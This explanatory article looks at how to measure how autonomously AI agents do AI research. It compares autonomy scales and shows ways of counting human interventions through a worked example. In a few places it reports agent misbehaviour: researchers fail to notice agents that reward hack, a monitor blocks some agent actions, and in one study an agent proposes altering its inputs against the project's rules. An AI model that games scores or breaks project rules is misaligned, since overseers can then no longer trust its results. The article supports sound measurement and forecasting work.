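# How to Measure Autonomous AI Research: Counting Human Interventions

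## What is being claimed when AI research is called autonomous

Autonomous AI research is research on artificial intelligence that AI systems carry out with little or no human help. Companies, forecasters and academics use the phrase, and near-synonyms such as "end to end" and "fully automated", but rarely specify how much help it allows. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from a small language model's training data improves its arithmetic. She gives the question to an AI system and starts it five times. The system writes code, trains models and produces five papers. It asks her whether two nearly identical documents count as duplicates and which folder holds the test questions, and she answers. The server crashes once, and she restarts it. She then reads the five papers and submits the best one to a workshop. The AI system wrote every word of that paper,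 but people can reasonably disagree about whether it did the research autonomously.

Published claims leave the same room for disagreement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, lists a 2025 workshop paper as the first "fully AI-generated" paper to pass peer review. It came from AI Scientist-v2, a system by the company Sakana that worked without human-coded templates. "AI-generated" describes who wrote the text, and the remark about templates rules out one kind of preparation, but neither shows who chose the topic or picked that paper for submission.

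### What a research agent is

An AI research agent combines a large language model, which reads and produces text, with a harness. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a working procedure. Tools let the agent edit files, run programs or start a job on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used for most AI training.

The agent works in a loop. The harness gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes its next action, such as a command to start a training run. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the record, and the steps repeat. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished, the budget runs out or a person stops it.

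In a post for developers, NVIDIA describes a setup in which OpenAI's GPT 5.5 runs inside the company's coding harness, Codex, with access to a GPU and NVIDIA's training software. Under the heading "full-stack autonomy", NVIDIA lists tasks such as installing software, managing memory and disk space, and launching and monitoring experiments. These tasks used to take up a lot of researchers' time. But an agent could do all of them unaided and still depend on a person for the idea that the experiment tests.

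### The research pipeline

The research pipeline is the sequence of work from choosing a question to reporting a result. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, maps this pipeline for AI companies, listing more than sixty tasks in six phases. The title refers to a US government database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. The list draws on earlier literature and the authors' own brainstorming, and the paper presents it as a first attempt. Epoch AI notes that the newsletter in which it appeared gives only its authors' views. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applied the scheme to the company's own records of how researchers use coding agents. The middle column of the table below follows OpenAI's short descriptions of the phases, and the examples come from the imagined study of duplicates.

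| Phase | What it covers | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing to study duplicates and not some other feature of the data |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning a comparison of two models that differ only in their training data |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the program that removes duplicates |
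| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching a training run and restarting it after a crash |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work | Checking whether the gap in arithmetic scores could be chance |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing the paper |

An agent works end to end if it covers every stage of the pipeline that a claim names and hands no stage back to a person. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on the list of stages, and lists differ. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the same work into four stages: coming up with and prioritizing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. It places writing code and collecting datasets under design, whereas Epoch AI has a separate phase for building. An agent that "designs its own experiments"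 might therefore have planned a study or debugged a script for one. The paper's list also has no stage for communication, so an agent could cover all four stages without writing a paper.

Claims of autonomy usually differ most on direction-setting, the start of the pipeline, which means deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares it to how the company's employees gain responsibility. Junior staff carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced staff receive a goal and work out the approach, and the most senior decide which problems deserve attention. Anthropic reports that its Claude models can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still fall well short of them in choosing goals. OpenAI similarly reports that its people set the research priorities and judge which results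 to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its coding agents produce.

A list of human tasks may also become outdated. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo of key takeaways, which AI systems might skip if they had other ways of communicating with each other. It also notes that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like current research. An agent might then leave several boxes in the table empty without needing a person to fill them.

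### Coverage, intervention and quality

The word "autonomous" conflates three properties of a piece of research. Coverage is how many stages the agent carries out. Intervention is how much people do within those stages while the agent works. Quality is how good the result is. An agent can do well on any one and poorly on the others, so a claim about one gives little information about the rest.

Even within a single phase of research, it is hard to tell how much of the work agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a later update on the same internal measurements, estimates that agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Monitoring and launching are both part of running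 experiments, so a company could truthfully report that its agents "run experiments" based on the monitoring alone.

Interventions are counted from launch, the moment the agent starts work on its initial brief. The initial brief is everything people give the agent before launch: the question and any plan, code, data and rules. An intervention is any human act after launch that affects the agent's work, including approvals and repairs. A steering intervention is one that changes the agent's research question, method, interpretation or choice of result.

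By these definitions, the researcher in the duplicates study intervened four times. She answered two questions, restarted a server and selected among five papers. Two of these were steering interventions, because her ruling on near-identical documents set part of the method and her selection determined which result would be made public. The other two, pointing to a folder and restarting the server, kept the work going without changing its direction. Her choice of the research question was arguably the most consequential thing she did, but it is not counted because she made it before launch.

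She could also have lowered the count while giving the agent just as much help. If she had written in the initial brief that near-identical documents count as duplicates, the agent would have had no reason to ask, and the project log would show one steering intervention instead of two. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence that the person's knowledge matters in this way. It examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026, and found that Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the field. These were coding sessions of all kinds, and only some of them can have been research, but the pattern suggests that a low count may partly reflect the person who wrote the instructions rather than the agent.

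A low count also doesn't guarantee a good result. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which covers OpenAI's later figures, reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. People may also fail to intervene because they missed a problem. *Human guided agentic research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers already struggle to manage a handful of agents and do not notice when the agents "reward hack", that is, get a high score in a way that defeats its purpose. The post is based on the experience of one researcher and some colleagues. If this is common, some of the projects with the fewest interventions will have low counts because nobody watched them closely.

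Measures of activity are also a poor substitute for measures of quality. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor, a figure it derived from the time agents spent running. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, described this as more than three days of research *output*. But an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment counts as a full workday in OpenAI's ratio, even though the experiment may contribute nothing to its research.

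### Agent-assisted and agent-led work

In agent-assisted work, a person makes the research decisions and the agent carries out parts of the work. The typical session in Anthropic's study of Claude Code was agent-assisted, with people making most of the decisions about what to do and Claude making most of those about how to do it. In agent-led work, the agent completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and corrects it.

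The second term can sound stronger than it is. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), published on the technology site Engadget, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "leads" about a quarter of its research and development. The word comes from a six-step scale by Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, it means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The definition doesn't limit the number of corrections. It also applies to tasks, which vary in size. An agent that watches one training run from start to finish leads that task, and so does an agent that takes the duplicates study from a one-line question to a finished paper.

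### What an agent can do and what it may do

A person may intervene because the agent would otherwise fail, or because the organization requires a person's involvement regardless of the agent's ability. An approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person permits it to continue, can be an intervention of the second kind. Suppose the researcher's university requires her signature before any training run that costs more than $1,000. The agent stops, she signs, and her signature is logged as an intervention, even though the agent had planned the run correctly and needed no advice.

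Chan and colleagues propose separate measurements for capability and permission. For capability, they suggest giving the same research tasks to AI systems alone, to people alone and to mixed teams. The experimenters would decide in advance what people in the mixed teams may do, such as reviewing the AI's output, redirecting its approach, providing context or taking over a subtask. If the AI systems alone did best, that would suggest greater potential for automation. For permission, they suggest that companies keep a list of the actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including those that need none. A company could make its list more permissive even if its agents had not improved, for instance because it was in a hurry.

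Controls can also work without a person. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the share of research that AI performs and the oversight of its agents as separate things to measure. According to Mint, every action by the company's agents passes through a monitor before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and refers about 50 cases a week to people. A software check is not an approval gate because no person gives permission, and a count of human acts would leave out nearly all of this control.

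Limits on what a system is permitted to do can rule out full autonomy by definition. Anthropic, again as Mint reports it, describes a fully autonomous system as one that identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution and deploys it without human involvement. Under that description, a company that always required a human signature before deployment would never have a fully autonomous system, however capable its agents became.

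### Why forecasters need a measurable standard

Forecasters try to predict when AI systems will take over AI research because many expect that step to speed up AI progress sharply, but they disagree on the date. In Epoch AI's 2024 interviews, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, eight researchers gave widely different predictions, although all expected engineering tasks to drive automation over the following five years. Some of that spread may reflect different views of the future and some different meanings of "automation", but nobody can separate the two without a shared definition. Without a direct measure, forecasters have extrapolated from what is easier to count, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Epoch AI calls this streetlighting, after the habit of searching where the light is good. Epoch AI's own scale does not fully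 solve the problem of measurement, since the top rating requires "little or no human involvement" without a definition of "little".

This difficulty matters in practice when someone has to score a forecast such as "AI research will be automated by the end of 2028". If agents routinely produced work like the duplicates study by then, one judge would mark the forecast correct because agents wrote the code and the papers, while another would mark it wrong because a person chose each question and picked the best of five attempts. The company plans behind such forecasts are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports. The two judges would have to agree beforehand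 on which stages the agent must cover, what people may do before and after launch, and how good the result must be. They would also need records of all five attempts.

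## Scales that rank autonomy in levels

Most descriptions of how independently an AI system does research use numbered levels, from little or no AI at the bottom to little or no human involvement at the top. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap by a network of scientists who work on automated research, notes that recent surveys have largely stopped treating automation as a yes-or-no matter. It presents a three-level scale as typical: a tool carries out well-defined tasks under direct supervision, an analyst works within boundaries that people set, and a scientist forms hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry.

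The two judges who disagreed about the duplicates study could adopt such a scale before scoring the forecast. They would have to choose among scales that measure different things, then agree on what the chosen scale's wording means.

### Epoch AI's rubric, AL0 to AL5

Anthropic rates its own research tasks with the six-step rubric that Epoch AI published in June 2026, and labels the steps AL0 to AL5, for automation level. Epoch AI's authors had used the rubric to rate each task on their list by how far they thought current AI systems automated it. The levels are:

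- AL0, not used: AI adds nothing.
- AL1, marginal: AI is occasionally convenient for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but doesn't change how the work is done or who does it.
- AL2, assists: AI brings "meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task", while a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything.
- AL3, collaborates: AI does "large chunks under close human direction", and the person still makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
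- AL4, leads: AI completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves its outputs.
- AL5, autonomous: AI works "end to end with little or no human involvement".

AL0, AL1 and AL2 differ mainly in how much AI helps, since a person drives the work at all three. From AL3 upwards, the levels differ in how much of the task AI does and how closely a person directs it. Work changes from agent-assisted to agent-led between AL3 and AL4, so the share of work that Anthropic says Claude leads depends on how its raters separate AL3 from AL4.

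A rating also depends on how finely the rater divides the work. Epoch AI's authors split a task whenever AI could plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also tried to divide tasks more finely when they call for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. For example, an agent might monitor training runs without help while a person launches each one. If "running experiments" is a single task, AL3 seems about right. If launching and monitoring are separate tasks, monitoring gets AL5 and launching gets AL0. The authors call their ratings "quite subjective" and hope others will find better methods.

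### Who intervenes and who verifies

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) ranks systems by how much people intervene in the scientific process. The scale covers all the sciences. King co-created Adam, a laboratory robot that tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. Levels 0 and 1 cover ordinary computing and single bounded tasks, such as analyzing a dataset. At level 2, the system joins several tasks but needs "substantial human selection, information transfer or approval", and people "intervene repeatedly". At level 3, it chooses experiments, runs them and updates its model, but people set the question and the range of experiments beforehand. At level 4, it forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field. At level 5, it identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and produces knowledge "without human intervention in the discovery process".

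Work becomes agent-led between levels 2 and 3, where people start making most of their contribution before launch rather than after it. The number of interventions should drop sharply at that point, but it may not drop further at level 4, where people also specify "review points". A level 4 project with a monthly review could have more interventions than a level 3 project that ran without any, even though the system decides more at level 4.

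King wants autonomy reported separately from capability, reliability and the importance of the results. He notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. Other scales combine these properties. In *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025), the highest level requires a system both to work without human intervention and to surpass human capabilities in research, so a system that worked entirely alone but no better than an average scientist would not qualify.

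*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, bases the main division between its levels on who verifies the work. At L0, people do everything. At L1, AI helps with pieces such as summarizing papers. At L2, "human-verified, AI-executed", AI writes and runs code, analyzes results and may go through a whole pipeline, but people decide whether to continue a line of work and accept its results. At L3, AI coordinates most of the work, and people supervise and handle exceptions. At L4, ordinary progress no longer depends on any person, although institutions may still oversee and audit the research.

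The line between agent-assisted and agent-led work therefore falls between L2 and L3, and automating more of the research pipeline is not enough to put a system at L3. *AutoResearch AI* puts Sakana's two systems, The AI Scientist and AI Scientist-v2, at L2. Both go from an idea to a finished paper, but researchers still have to check whether the paper is valid and new.

Under this test, agents whose work still needs checking stay at L2, even if a laboratory's staff never read it and the number of interventions falls to zero. But the level also depends on the quality of the work. An L3 system must produce "scientifically credible outputs" without routine checks, and a rater can only establish that by checking many of its outputs.

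### Stages and closed loops

In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank systems by how many stages of research they chain together and whether results feed back into later work. At L0 and L1, a person directs the work while AI assists or uses tools. An L2 system completes one bounded stage alone, such as reviewing a paper. An L3 system chains several stages, and an L4 system uses its results to decide its next step. Ding and colleagues treat L5, open-ended research, as an aspiration and leave it off their map of existing systems.

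They also divide L4 into mechanical and validated loops. In a mechanical loop, the system repeats or adjusts an experiment in response to an internal score. In a validated loop, it revises a scientific hypothesis after an outside check, such as a physical measurement. Of the nine L4 systems they found, only CAMEO, a materials research platform older than today's language-model agents, had a validated loop.

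Both of Sakana's systems are at L4 on this scale, with mechanical loops. *AutoResearch AI* puts them at L2. The two surveys' ratings can both fit the same facts, since the software can run experiments in a loop and still need a person to check its papers.

An agent can also move up the scale of Ding and colleagues without needing less help. They record where people enter each system's work, and they place CAMEO at L4 even though people could enter at every step. A paper-reviewing agent called Proactive Reviewer has no human entry points but is at L2. CAMEO's rating is somewhat surprising because the levels depend partly on whether a system runs experiments without approval at each step.

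### The role of the researcher or user

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine learning researchers, defines levels from the researcher's point of view. Level 0 involves no AI. At level 1, AI is a consultant that answers questions, and at level 2 it is a typist that writes code or text but doesn't run anything. At level 3, "collaborator", the agent carries out a task, and the researcher reviews the output and assigns the next one. At level 4, "research associate", the agent follows a research plan and continues from one experiment to the next without waiting for the researcher. The authors' longest session at this level ran for over 20 hours without human intervention.

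Even so, they describe "intermittent human review and course correction" as an integral part of level 4. The researcher periodically reads the agent's report, changes priorities and refines the plan. All of these can be steering interventions, so the highest level on this scale resembles AL4 more than AL5.

A level 4 project also involves people before the long unattended stretch begins. The researcher supplies a question, tools and data, and any earlier work. The agent asks clarifying questions and drafts a plan, and the researcher approves it. The answers and the approval count as interventions because the project has already launched, with the agent working on its initial brief, when the agent asks its questions. A team that started counting only after approving the plan would report fewer interventions for the same project.

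*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences to an agent that plans and acts on its own initiative, so agent-led work begins roughly at this level. An approver only resolves problems that stop the agent and signs off on consequential actions. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise affect the work.

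These roles show differences that don't appear in a count of interventions. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent about to write up its findings. At the consultant level, it may ask the user what kind of report they want. At the approver level, it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The user replies once in both cases, but has to work out an answer only as a consultant.

In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) note that most measures of autonomy rely on capability tests. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on simple tasks. Their "user" can also be another AI system, so an agent that another agent constantly corrected would have a low level of autonomy even with no human intervention.

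### One project on six scales

The duplicates study shows how much these scales differ. The researcher chose the question, answered two of the agent's questions, restarted a server and submitted the best of five papers. Suppose also that in each attempt the agent noticed that its first result could be due to chance and trained more models to check.

Epoch AI designed its rubric for types of task rather than single projects, but the study as a whole fits AL4. The agent took a short request most of the way to a result, and the researcher corrected and approved the work. Individual tasks range from AL0, for choosing the question, to AL5, for writing the text. On King's scale, the study is at level 3, because the agent ran its own experiments within a question that a person had set. A strict rater could argue for level 2, because a person selected substantially by choosing one paper out of five.

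*AutoResearch AI* would put the study at L2, because the researcher decided which paper was fit to submit. The study reaches L4 on Ding and colleagues' scale, because the results of one experiment led to the next, and level 4 on Zimmer and colleagues' scale, because the agent did not wait for her between experiments. Feng and colleagues' levels are harder to apply, because they depend on why the agent asked about near-identical documents. The researcher was a consultant (level 3) if the agent was requesting advice, or an approver (level 4) if it could not continue without an answer.

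| Scale | What the levels measure | What the top level requires | Does it state a number of interventions? | Duplicates study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, AL0 to AL5 | How much of a task AI does and how closely people direct it | The whole task with "little or no human involvement" | No | AL4 |
| King, 0 to 5 | Human intervention in the scientific process | Finding important problems and solving them without intervention | Only at the top, where it is zero | 3, arguably 2 |
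| *AutoResearch AI*, L0 to L4 | Who controls, carries out and verifies the work | Research in which ordinary progress needs no person | No | L2 |
| Ding and colleagues, L0 to L5 | Stages chained and loops closed | Open-ended research; L4, the highest level in use, requires a closed loop | No | L4 |
| Zimmer and colleagues, 0 to 4 | How deeply AI enters a researcher's work | Experiments that continue without waiting, with intermittent human review | No | 4 |
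| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | The user's role | No user involvement except an off-switch | Only at the top, where it is zero | 3 or 4 |

The number of interventions has little effect on most of these ratings. Suppose the researcher had put both answers in the initial brief, and the agent had restarted the server and submitted a paper itself. With no interventions, the study would probably rise to AL5. It would stay at King's level 3, because the question was still hers, and at Zimmer and colleagues' level 4, which is already the top. Suppose instead that she had reviewed every experiment and assigned the next one, intervening forty times in all. The study would fall to AL3, to King's level 2 and to Zimmer and colleagues' level 3. Ding and colleagues might rate it L4 in both cases, as their rating of CAMEO suggests.

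### The boundary between AL4 and AL5

Epoch AI's rubric doesn't clearly separate AL4, where a person supervises, corrects and approves, from AL5, where there is "little or no" human involvement. Because AL5 allows a little involvement, an agent that needed one correction in a week of work could get either rating.

"Little" could refer to the number of human acts, the time they took or their effect. A rater who counted acts might call the researcher's four acts in the duplicates study little involvement, but a rater who looked at effects would disagree, because two of the acts were steering interventions.

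It is also unclear whether "involvement" includes the initial brief. AL4 work starts from a "high-level ask", but the wording of AL5 includes nothing about starting instructions. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a ten-page plan that specifies every comparison, then leaves it alone until the paper is finished. A rater could choose AL5 by counting only what the researcher does after launch, or defend AL3 by calling the plan close human direction. AL4 would not fit, because a ten-page plan is not a high-level ask.

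Approvals cause a similar problem. Requiring a human signature rules out full autonomy as Anthropic describes it, but an agent could still reach AL5 on Epoch AI's rubric if the rater counted the signature as "little" involvement. The rubric also doesn't distinguish a manager who signs without reading from one who spends a day checking the analysis.

### Other phrases that decide a rating

The term "high-level ask" is vague. The one-sentence question in the duplicates study seems to qualify. But Zimmer and colleagues advise researchers to give as much detail as they can, preferably with working code and notes on approaches that have already failed. An agent given that much detail might reach the top of their scale and still miss AL4 because the ask was not high-level.

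King's phrase "intervene repeatedly" specifies neither a number nor a period. Two interventions would fit the phrase, but they might amount to close control in an afternoon's experiment and would hardly matter in a six-month project. King's description of level 3 also omits how many repairs or corrections a system can need before it drops to level 2.

The word "routine" has the same weakness in *AutoResearch AI*. A researcher who reads every result is clearly verifying routinely, and one who responds only to an alarm is clearly handling exceptions. But many laboratories would probably do something in between, such as checking one result in ten, and the definition leaves unclear whether that is L2 or L3. Likewise, "intermittent" review in the guide by Zimmer and colleagues could mean every hour or every week.

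Some evidence suggests that raters disagree about autonomy levels. Ding and colleagues asked a second person to rate ten of their systems without seeing the first ratings. The two raters agreed on the autonomy level for only 50% of the systems, while they agreed on which code and other materials the developers had released for 90%. The sample was tiny, and the second rater read only abstracts while the first had read full papers, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information. Ding and colleagues treat the levels as coarse labels.

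### The case for and against levels

Levels are simple, and they are useful even when nobody kept a log of human acts, because a rater needs only a description of what the agent and the people did. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* argues that a ladder is valuable because it puts a system on a specific rung instead of declaring it autonomous as a whole. If a company reported AL3 for designing experiments and AL5 for monitoring them, readers would learn more than from the word "autonomous".

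Levels can also account for human judgement. In a plain count, pointing the agent to a folder and choosing the best of five papers each add one intervention. A scale can give more weight to choosing the paper because that choice determines the result. Ding and colleagues separate judgement from carrying out experiments because a system can automate research tasks while people still decide whether the evidence is good enough.

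Autonomy levels can be compared only within a single scale. Ding and colleagues use L4 to mean a closed loop, while *AutoResearch AI* uses it for research that no longer needs people for ordinary progress. The names of levels are also inconsistent. Zimmer and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI system at level 1, while Feng and colleagues use it for a person at level 3. King argues for one shared framework to replace several overlapping ones, but his own currently exists alongside others.

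A single level also hides variation within a project, so *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model built with the help of AI agents, describes autonomy task by task. Averaging levels across tasks is not a good solution either, because the step from AL1 to AL2 in Epoch AI's rubric need not equal the step from AL4 to AL5. A rise in the average from 2.5 to 3.0 could reflect slightly better assistance on many tasks or full automation of a few.

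Feng and colleagues propose assisted evaluation, which bases levels on observation. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls below a chosen pass mark, it tries again with a user who may give approvals, then with one who may also give advice, and so on. The evaluators log the help and assign a level based on the least help the agent needs to pass. This may be less than the help an agent happens to receive in ordinary use. In the duplicates study, for example, the agent might have chosen a sensible definition of a duplicate if nobody had answered its question.

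The procedure can take five rounds, although evaluators can skip some by starting at the level they expect. It also requires a pass mark, which is easy to set for tasks with known answers. For the duplicates study, the evaluators would first have to agree on what makes a paper good enough.

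## Ways to count human interventions

Two people can get very different numbers from the same log of human acts, depending on which acts they include and what they divide by. The log still seems to leave less room for interpretation than an autonomy level, because a person either sent the agent a message or didn't.

Suppose the researcher from the duplicates study follows it up with a larger project. An experienced person would need about 80 hours for the work, which involves 60 consequential decisions, such as which models to train and which comparisons to report. The agent needs 40 hours. It repeats the final stage five times, and each run ends in its own analysis and draft paper. The log shows 13 interventions after launch:

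| Intervention | Number | Hours after launch | What the researcher did | Her time in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory approval | 3 | 2, 13, 24 | Signed for each training run that cost more than $1,000 | 6 minutes |
| Repair | 2 | 9, 22 | Restarted a server; cleared a full disk | 24 minutes |
| Answer | 4 | 0.5, 1, 10, 25 | Ruled on near-identical documents; located the test questions; chose the model sizes; gave the page limit | 20 minutes |
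| Method correction | 2 | 12, 34 | Had the agent train both models on equal amounts of text; asked for a stricter check against chance | 40 minutes |
| Changed question | 1 | 23 | Switched from whether removing duplicates helps to which duplicates matter | 30 minutes |
| Choice among runs | 1 | 40 | Read the five drafts and picked one | 3 hours |

### What counts as one intervention

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines an intervention as an unbroken series of steps during which the person is in control. This definition works when people take over the agent's task, but in research they often send instructions while the agent stays in control. A single message can also contain several instructions.

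*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition model. The paper lists nine human acts, including the brief and the decision to stop. In one of them, a human told the agent to propose bolder hypotheses, check each one for novelty and consider five example directions. A rater who counted instructions could get seven from that act alone. In the worked log, each instruction counts separately, so the researcher can't lower the total by combining several in one message.

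### The initial brief

Every researcher, human or AI, needs an assignment, which is a good reason to leave the brief out of the count even though it can replace later instructions. Studies differ on whether to count it. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026), a case study in which an agent wrote a four-page paper on machine learning for climate research, includes the brief among its four "steering events". Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, include it among 16 interventions in a multi-week study of copper-zinc catalysts. Without the brief, the counts would be three and 15.

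Counting the brief as an intervention adds only one to the total, however long the brief is. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave an agent about 7,300 words of instructions and a separate 2,400-word procedure for choosing a question. The brief in the duplicates study was a single question. Counting words would show the difference but would be a poor measure of help, since some of Fujimura's instructions are rules about things like storage and privacy.

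A brief can also change during a project. Safdar and Saadeldin amended theirs at least four times after launch. Each amendment is an intervention, even though the new text becomes part of the brief.

### Approvals, repairs and restarts

Counting approvals that only satisfy a rule, like the researcher's three signatures, could make the agent look less capable than it is. But these approvals matter for measuring how often the agent had to wait for a person, since the researcher could have refused.

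Some approvals also contain research decisions. Of the nine that Fei and colleagues list, one moved computing time from one planned calculation to a different series, and another accepted calculations that had missed the strict criterion for completion. It seems reasonable to count a response to an approval request as steering if the person refuses, attaches a change or picks among options.

A repair such as restarting a server requires no research judgment, but the project might have ended without it, and a claim that an agent works end to end usually includes running the experiments. A repair can also speed up the research. In *Pando* (2026), an agent spent 25.5 hours improving a tool that infers the rule behind a language model's yes-or-no decisions. People noticed that the graphics processors were often idle and rewrote the evaluation code, which then ran five times faster. They gave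 the agent no ideas, but the faster code let it test many more of its own.

A person who restarts an agent contributes little if they only tell it to continue. Four of the human inputs in *Pando* were of this kind, given after the agent's context window was full. A person contributes more by restarting the agent with new instructions. In *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, a person sent the agent back to generating ideas because the first attempt lacked empirical significance, and allowed it to install software it had avoided. The person was judging the first result as well as giving new instructions. Someone who restarts an agent whenever its results disappoint is also selecting among runs, even if nobody compares them side by side.

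### Answers, corrections and changed questions

An agent that asks a question deserves some credit for noticing what it doesn't know, but the answer can still determine the result. An evaluator can classify each answer as either a fact that the agent had no way to find or a judgment that it could have made itself. For example, the location of the test questions and the page limit are facts, while the ruling on near-identical documents and the choice of model sizes are judgments about method.

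Published logs differ in how they separate steering from clarification. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* treats a reminder that references don't count toward the page limit as steering. In *Pando*, the agent proposed to alter the inputs it was analyzing, and people replied that this broke the project's rules. The paper classifies their reply as a clarification, but it would count as steering under the definition used for the duplicates study because it ruled out a method.

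Method corrections belong in almost any count, because they suggest that the agent was about to make a mistake. But the agent might have found the problem later, or the person might have been wrong. People in *Pando* once encouraged the agent to try a technique that it had considered and set aside, and the technique didn't help, as the agent had expected.

A change to the research question is harder to classify. It may have the largest effect of any act in the worked log, because it changes what the whole project is about. But people also change their questions when their interests change, which has no bearing on the agent's ability. If the claim is only that the agent can investigate a question it is given, the new question arguably starts a new project with its own launch. If the claim is that the agent can also set the direction of the research, the change counts against it.

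Hints about direction can also have a large effect without naming a question or a method. In *Pando*, after the agent had run 21 experiments with small adjustments and made no progress, the researchers told it to "try more radical approaches". The agent then came up with the idea that first let its tool beat an existing interpretability method. The paper calls this hint the most consequential of 22 human inputs. But a later request for "ground-breaking ideas" led to four and a half hours of experiments that all made the tool worse. Each hint adds one to the count, despite their very different effects.

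### Choosing among several runs

A researcher who picks the best of five runs contributes nothing to any of them but can greatly improve what readers see. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of producing a good paper, the runs are independent, and the researcher can recognize a good paper. The chance that she has at least one to submit is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Someone who reads only the submitted paper would overestimate how reliable the agent is.

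A researcher's choice among runs counts as one intervention whether she picks from five runs or 500. A log therefore needs to include the total number of runs next to the choice, counting those that failed or that she stopped early.

Fujimura tried to remove this kind of selection by committing in advance to report every run. He decided to include a pilot among the five reported runs after seeing its result and those of three later runs, and he ended the series one run early. He discloses both changes to the plan. Readers see every output of the final instructions, but he had arrived at those instructions by revising them between 13 earlier development runs.

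### Edits to the paper and feedback from another AI

Editing a finished paper changes the research if it changes the interpretation, for example by weakening a claim, but not if it only corrects spelling. Edits are easy to leave out of a log because they come after the agent has finished. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* lists its four steering events, then separately reports that a person had another AI model reformat the paper and check its citations. If the claim is that the agent produced a paper ready for submission, that work belongs in the count. Fei and colleagues avoided the problem by publishing their system's prose unedited, including a reference to a "companion study" that was an earlier draft of the same paper.

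A count of human interventions leaves out feedback from other AIs, although that feedback can change the research as much as a person's comments would. In Fujimura's system, a second model criticized the agent's candidate questions, making 21 to 26 points per run. The criticism never changed which question the agent chose, but in every run it changed how the agent measured or compared things. A third model then reviewed the drafts. The agents fully adopted 29 of its 40 findings and partly adopted the other 11. In one run, the reviewer noticed that scrambled data had produced effects as large as those from the real data, and the final paper no longer claimed an effect.

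Leaving AI feedback out of the count makes sense if the claim is about the whole system of models, but is misleading if it is about one agent. A person who passes on AI feedback intervenes if they choose which comments the agent sees. Fujimura had a fourth AI relay the reviews word for word.

### Measures for a single project

The raw count is the simplest measure, and it is 13 for the worked log. Routine acts can make up most of it. In *Pando*, 15 of the 22 human inputs dealt with setup and process, such as logging in and reminding the agent to record its experiments.

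Counting only steering interventions removes most of this noise, but raters must judge which interventions count as steering. The worked log has eight interventions once approvals and repairs are excluded. A rater who counts only the corrections, the changed question and the choice among runs gets four, while one who also counts the two answers that set the method gets six.

To compare projects of different lengths, a rater can divide the amount of work by the number of interventions:

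hours per intervention = hours a person would need / interventions = 80 / 13 ≈ 6.2

A faster computer doesn't change the result, because the measure uses the time a person would need for the project. But that time is an estimate, and if another expert put it at 120 hours, the same log would give one intervention per 9.2 hours.

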